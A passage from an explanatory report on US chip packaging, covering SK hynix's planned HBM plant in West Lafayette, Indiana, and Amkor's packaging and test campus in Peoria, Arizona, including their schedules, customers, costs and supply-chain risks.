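A group of residents sued in June 2025 to reverse the rezoning, according to the socialist news site WSWS (2026). The campaign's organizers hoped delay would hurt the project. "The lawsuits buy us time," Stop Heavy Industry wrote in *Why the Lawsuits Matter for Slowing SK hynix* (2025), pointing to the construction deadline for the tax credit. SK hynix started building anyway. The city and the residents settled in November 2026, about two weeks before the scheduled trial, as Inside INdiana Business reported in *West Lafayette reaches settlement with residents who sued over SK Hynix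 project* (2026). The agreements still needed a judge's approval.

The dispute only partly explains the new production date. Herald Economy still reported the original target in April 2026, almost a year after the council's vote and ten months after the lawsuit began. The newspaper may have been repeating an old date, but it had no sign then that the dispute had changed the target date.

### Research with Purdue

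SK hynix will also build a research line for advanced packaging. Customers, universities and suppliers will be able to use it to develop new packaging methods, make prototypes and test their performance, as 권 reports in *SK하이닉스, 美서 HBM 첫 생산…인디애나팹 2029년 가동* (2026). For example, an accelerator designer could test a new arrangement of memory and logic before ordering it in volume.

At the groundbreaking, the company signed a framework agreement with Purdue for joint research on advanced packaging, according to Purdue University's *SK hynix breaks ground on $4 billion advanced packaging production facility*. Lundstrom said more than 35 Purdue faculty members work in the field. He said SK hynix was also interested in "compute in memory," doing some calculations inside the memory chip. This would save some of the time and energy that accelerators spend moving data to and from memory.

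SK hynix probably chose Indiana in large part because of the research line. Arizona, which already has many fabs, was the main competitor for the plant. According to Lundstrom, when the new Commerce Secretary asked SK hynix why it had chosen Indiana, the company named Purdue first. The supply of engineers was another attraction, since universities within 250 miles of Indianapolis award about 30% of the country's engineering degrees.

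### What the plant protects against

The plant would be most useful if something stopped SK hynix's packaging lines in Korea but left its fabs running. After a fire or a long power failure in Cheongju, for instance, the company could send more wafers to Indiana. The benefit would depend on how many Indiana lines were free, and most would already be busy in a memory shortage.

A war or blockade that cut off South Korea would also cut off the plant's wafers. SK hynix could keep some in reserve. A plant that processes 300,000 wafers a year would need 75,000 for a three-month supply, which would fit in 3,000 standard boxes of 25. Storing them would be easy, but the company would have to hold back memory that customers want now. Micron plans to make DRAM in New York, but SK hynix could not simply substitute a rival's dies, because the vias, bumps and base die have to match.

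The plant offers even less protection if Taiwan is cut off. TSMC packages most accelerators there, so HBM from Indiana would normally have to cross the Pacific again to be used. American packaging plants, including Amkor's in Arizona, could use some of this memory if they had enough capacity and a supply of logic dies. SK hynix might also run short of base dies, since TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan.

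The plant will eventually give the United States trained workers and production lines for a step it now lacks. A complete American supply chain for HBM would also need a DRAM fab, which 신 calls the last piece of the puzzle in *HBM 웨이퍼도 미국서?* (2026).

### The talks with Intel

SK hynix may eventually build that fab. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company was talking with Intel about making memory in the United States. SK hynix could lease part of the chipmaking complex Intel is building in Ohio, or form a joint venture with Intel and large cloud companies that want a secure supply of memory, according to the Reuters article *SK Hynix in talks with Intel about deal to make memory chips* (2026), carried by Tuoi Tre News. One source called the talks exploratory. SK hynix said it was considering more production bases but had decided nothing, as Jo reported in *SK hynix in talks with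 Intel over US memory production* (2026). There is no sign that the companies had reached a deal by early December.

Both governments could influence the outcome. Washington wants more memory made in the United States and owns part of Intel. South Korea treats advanced memory as sensitive, and its trade ministry said it would review any plan that involved a "national core technology." Production would cost much more in Ohio than in Korea. Even so, Chey Tae-won, who chairs SK hynix's parent group, said in July that he thought the company needed to build a factory in the United States.

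A deal would help the Indiana plant only if SK hynix made DRAM suitable for HBM in Ohio. Reuters could not establish which chips the companies were considering, and they might choose NAND flash instead. Intel does not expect to complete the two Ohio plants until 2030 and 2031. SK hynix would then have to install its own process and raise its yield, so West Lafayette will almost certainly depend on Korean wafers for its first few years.

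## Amkor in Peoria: packaging and testing chips made by others

Other companies will send finished wafers to Amkor in Peoria and pay it to turn them into packaged, tested chips. Amkor will not design or sell chips there.

### What an OSAT sells

An OSAT such as Amkor sells a service and never owns the silicon, which the chip designer buys from a foundry, usually TSMC. The OSAT does buy most of the other materials, including the substrates. In the second quarter of 2026, Amkor's materials costs equaled about 53% of its sales, labor 10%, depreciation 9% and other manufacturing costs 12%, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026). Packaging brought in 88% of sales and testing 12%.

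Profits depend heavily on how busy the factories are, because an idle machine costs almost as much as a working one. On its July earnings call, Amkor (2026) told investors that average factory utilization had risen from the 50-percent range to the 70-percent range during the first half of the year. Revenue was 26% higher than a year earlier, and operating income more than doubled. A new plant lowers profits at first, because Amkor has to pay for the building, machines and staff before customers approve the first package.

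Phones and tablets are Amkor's largest market, with 42% of sales. Computing, which covers PCs as well as AI data centers, accounts for 22%.

### A wafer's path through the plant

The campus will have lines for bumping, probing, assembly and testing. A wafer from TSMC's fabs in nearby Phoenix would typically go through four stages:

1. In bumping, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, open tiny holes in it above each die's contacts, and plate copper and solder into the holes. They then strip off the film and melt the solder into rounded bumps.
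2. In probing, fine needles touch the contacts of each die while it is still part of the wafer, and a tester checks the circuits. Amkor can then leave the bad dies out of expensive packages. Some products go through probing before bumping.
3. In assembly, Amkor thins the wafer, saws it into dies and mounts the good ones. A simple package has one die soldered face down on a substrate. In a 2.5D package, the logic dies and HBM first go onto an interposer, much as in CoWoS. OSATs can build organic interposers themselves but usually buy silicon ones from a foundry.
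4. In final test, machines run each package at full speed, often at high and low temperatures, and sort the working chips by performance.

A customer can buy the whole sequence or only part of it. Some wafers arrive with bumps already in place, and some packages come only for testing.

### Which packaging methods Arizona will have

Amkor and the government have so far confirmed only broad categories of packaging technology for the plant. NIST expects it to use 2.5D packaging and "other next generation technologies," but Amkor does not seem to have said which of its 2.5D methods it will install.

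Amkor may also use TSMC's methods in Peoria. In October 2024 the two companies signed a memorandum of understanding under which TSMC would buy packaging and testing there for customers of its Phoenix fabs. They said they would choose the methods together and gave CoWoS and Integrated Fan-Out (InFO) as examples. In fan-out packaging, the packager embeds a die in molding compound and builds wiring that extends past the die's edges. Apple has used InFO for its phone processors for years. The memorandum did not commit either company to CoWoS in Arizona, and the agreement that followed in June 2026 does not specify a method either, according to Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026).

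Amkor has counterparts to the three versions of CoWoS. It assembles packages on silicon interposers, as in CoWoS-S. On the April earnings call, its chief executive, Kevin Engel, compared its SWIFT method to CoWoS-R and its S-Connect method to CoWoS-L, according to MarketBeat's *Amkor Technology Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By July, Amkor had 11 customers for 2.5D packaging and five for high-density fan-out, the family that includes SWIFT and S-Connect. It expected to launch four products in each category in 2026.

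The bridge version will take longer. Engel expected it around 2028, the year the Peoria plant is due to open. Because CoWoS-L is the mainstream packaging for AI chips, S-Connect may matter more for accelerators than Amkor's other methods. A designer who ordered S-Connect from Arizona in the first year would depend on a new process in a new factory. TSMC could reduce that risk by transferring CoWoS-L to Peoria, but Amkor would still have to reach a good yield with it.

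### What the planned output suggests

The only output figures for the plant are for the version the Commerce Department funded in 2024. NIST expected about 14,500 wafers and 3.7 million units a month to be "processed through its assembly and test equipment." That is about 255 units per wafer, or at most 277 mm² of wafer per unit, equivalent to a square less than 17 mm on a side.

A phone processor would fit in that area, but the interposer of a large accelerator would not. Even at the older size of 3.3 reticle fields, only about 17 interposers fit on a wafer. If Amkor used all 14,500 wafers for them, it would package about 250,000 accelerators a month, one-fifteenth of the planned number of units. The original plant therefore seems to have been intended mostly for smaller chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce also suggested this in July 2024, when it listed self-driving vehicles and smartphones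 alongside data centers as uses for the plant's output.

This calculation could be misleading, because the two figures may count different work. The wafer figure may cover only wafers that Amkor bumps or probes, while the unit figure may include chips that come only for testing. Amkor might also count a chip twice if it goes through both assembly and test. If the figures do count different work, small chips could make up most of the 3.7 million units while accelerators use much of the wafer capacity.

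The planned 14,500 wafers a month equal 10% to 12% of TSMC's estimated CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026, and only some of them would be for 2.5D packages.

### From $2 billion to $12 billion

Amkor has since planned a much larger campus.

| Date | Planned investment | Site | Planned workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | about $2 billion | about 56 acres | about 2,000 |
| October 2025 | $7 billion | 104 acres | up to 3,000 |
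| September 2026 | about $12 billion | 170 acres | more than 3,500 |

Amkor's first site was next to Vistancia, a large housing development in Peoria. In August 2025, Amkor exchanged it for a larger plot elsewhere in the city and broke ground there in October. It added another 67 acres in 2026 and says the campus has room to expand further.

Giel Rutten, then Amkor's chief executive, told analysts in late 2025 that the increase to $7 billion was entirely due to added capacity, not inflation, according to StockStory (2025). The budget has grown much faster than the workforce, from about $1 million of investment per job in the original plan to about $3.4 million in the current one. Amkor plans to make Peoria its most automated factory, which would explain part of the difference. A shift toward AI chips, which need more expensive assembly and test machines, could explain more of it.

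Phase 1 will have 33,000 m² of cleanroom. Phase 2 will add 60,000 m², with construction from late 2027 to the end of 2029. If output grows in proportion to floor area, the full campus will handle almost three times as much work as phase 1. Amkor doesn't seem to have published new wafer or unit figures, and the number of units could grow much more slowly than floor area if production shifts toward large AI packages.

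NIST expected mass production to begin at the end of 2027. Amkor now expects it to begin in early 2028, so the official start date has slipped by only a few months. In April 2026, Amkor was finishing the foundations and preparing to put up the steel frame, and it planned to complete the phase 1 building in 2027.

Amkor's chief financial officer, Megan Faust, told investors in April to expect modest revenue from Arizona in 2028, meaningful revenue by the end of 2029 and the plant's full effect in 2030. She said the schedule depended on customers, each of which has to approve, or "qualify," the new lines before ordering in volume. Accelerator designers probably can't count on much capacity in Peoria before 2029.

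### What the customers have promised

Apple was the first customer to back the project publicly, and it said it would be the plant's first and largest customer. When Amkor announced the plant, Jeff Williams, then Apple's chief operating officer, said the two companies had worked together for more than a decade on chips used in all Apple products. Neither company seems to have disclosed how many chips Apple has agreed to send to the plant.

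TSMC's ten-year agreement of June 2026 sets a framework for buying packaging and testing from Amkor. The announcement gives no volumes or prices. Buyers usually place separate orders later under such agreements, so TSMC may not have to buy any particular amount. The ten-year term still gives Amkor more reason to invest than the 2024 memorandum did.

In November 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, named Amkor and the Taiwanese OSAT Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL) as partners for packaging in the United States over the next four years, according to *Amkor shares jump after hours on new Nvidia packaging partnership* (2025). In July 2026, Nvidia agreed to make a prepayment for Amkor's US expansion and to develop packaging and test methods with the company.

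Amkor (2026) and Reuters' *Nvidia, Amkor strike $1.5 billion chip packaging deal* put the value of the whole multi-year agreement at $1.5 billion, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, described the prepayment itself as $1.5 billion. Engel's comments on the July call support Stanciuc's version. When an analyst asked when Amkor would receive the $1.5 billion, Engel replied that it was a prepayment, due in 2027.

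Amkor will return the money to Nvidia as it provides services in the United States, which Engel expected to take five to ten years. The prepayment therefore works much like a loan repaid in packaging. For example, $150 million of prepaid services a year would clear the balance in ten years. Nvidia has a strong reason to use the plant because it will already have paid for some of the work. The public terms do not show how many accelerators the money covers or what happens if Amkor is late.

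The prepayment would cover about an eighth of the $12 billion budget and is almost four times the CHIPS grant. It should arrive before the plant has any revenue.

Engel said in July that Amkor's projections showed phase 1 as "fully committed," and by September customer commitments had exceeded the planned space. But projections are weaker than firm orders, and that July Amkor's list of risks for investors still included the "absence of backlog and the short-term nature of our customers' commitments." Companies often repeat such warnings from one filing to the next, and Nvidia's prepayment is a clear exception to this one. It remains unclear what the other customers would owe if they sent Amkor fewer chips than planned.

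### Why Arizona's AI chips go to Taiwan

TSMC began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Phoenix in 2025, but those wafers go to Taiwan for packaging because TSMC's CoWoS lines are there. Intel has advanced packaging lines in New Mexico, but a designer cannot easily move a finished product to them. The dies, bumps and interposer must fit together, so the designer chooses a packaging method long before the first wafer is ready.

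Shipping AI chips from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging is cheap, as is shipping SK hynix's DRAM wafers. The main drawback is that the chips still depend on a factory in Taiwan.

Amkor's plant could most easily replace packaging in Asia for phone processors, which need no HBM and which Amkor already packages in large numbers. Many of those chips would still cross the Pacific after packaging, because companies assemble most phones in Asia.

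Whether the Peoria plant can spare accelerator chips a trip to Taiwan depends on how TSMC and Amkor divide the work. TSMC already pays OSATs to mount some finished CoWoS modules on substrates, but it usually does the more difficult chip-on-wafer step itself. If it did the same in Arizona, the logic dies would still have to go to Taiwan first. They could skip the trip only if Amkor also did the chip-on-wafer step in Peoria, or if TSMC did it at its own plant nearby.

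TSMC announced two advanced packaging plants for Arizona in March 2025, as part of a $100 billion expansion. In January 2026 it was applying for permits to build the first. Amkor expects to take a little over two years from groundbreaking to production. On a similar schedule, TSMC's first plant would be unlikely to start production before mid-2028. The plant would compete with Amkor for the most valuable work, and TSMC might keep that work for itself, since it isn't known to have promised Amkor any minimum orders. If packaging capacity were short, though, both companies' plants would probably be full.

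Wafer shipments to Taiwan will probably grow before they shrink, because TSMC's 3-nanometer plant in Arizona is due to start volume production months before Amkor's Peoria plant opens and perhaps two years before Amkor can package large volumes there.

Engel said the TSMC agreement would give customers a full US supply chain, from advanced silicon to tested, packaged devices (Reiser, 2026, *Amkor Stock Rises on Taiwan Semiconductor Partnership*). That could be true of the logic dies, but an accelerator packaged in Peoria in 2028 would need HBM from abroad, because SK hynix's Indiana plant will not yet be in mass production. It would almost certainly need a substrate from Asia too.

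### Costs and doubts

Amkor expects the Arizona plant to reduce its operating margin by about 1 to 2 percentage points starting in 2027, with some improvement in 2028. That would be $76 million to $152 million a year at the sales rate of the second quarter of 2026, about $7.6 billion a year. The costs come from depreciation and from hiring and training workers before production starts. Amkor had similar costs when it opened its plant in Vietnam. Faust expects the Arizona plant to raise the company's margin once it is running at full scale.

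Amkor needs to find more than 3,500 people in an area where TSMC and Intel are also hiring. It has arranged training partnerships with Arizona State University, Maricopa Community College, Purdue and other institutions. New graduates will still need experienced engineers to teach them, and most of Amkor's packaging experts work in Asia. Automation will mean fewer operators but more skilled technicians to keep the machines running.

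Substrates are another weak point because Amkor will have to import them. The main suppliers of substrates for large processors are in Japan, Taiwan and other parts of Asia. In April, Amkor reported late deliveries of advanced silicon, substrates and memory to its existing factories. When one customer's wafers failed to arrive, it usually had other work for the machines. Peoria will have fewer approved products in its first year, so a late delivery could leave a line idle.

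Amkor is also expanding in South Korea, where it has experienced staff and working production lines. It expected to finish a new assembly and test building in Songdo by the end of 2026, and it is moving less advanced work to Vietnam to make room for data center chips. In October, Nvidia agreed to provide up to $1.3 billion for more 2.5D and 3D packaging capacity in Korea, according to 智通财经's *AI智能体狂潮传导至先进封装! 英伟达加码Amkor(AMKR.US)产能，30亿美元合作打开增长空间* (2026). Amkor broke ground on a new building in Gwangju on October 29 as part of that deal, according to Evertiq's *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (2026).

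The Korean projects could delay the Arizona project by competing for engineers and scarce machines. They could also help it, because Amkor can perfect a package in Korea and then copy the process in Arizona. Nvidia is putting almost as much money into Korea as into Arizona, which suggests that it wants more packaging wherever Amkor can provide it. If the Peoria plant is late or expensive, Nvidia and other customers may use more Korean capacity instead.

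In October 2026, Amkor lowered its capital spending forecast, according to IT-Times' *Amkor Technology im Fokus* (2026). The earlier forecast of $2.5 billion to $3.0 billion already looked hard to reach, since Amkor had paid only $688 million for property and equipment in the first half of the year. The cut could mean that construction or equipment deliveries are running late, in Arizona or elsewhere, or that more of the bills will come due in 2027.
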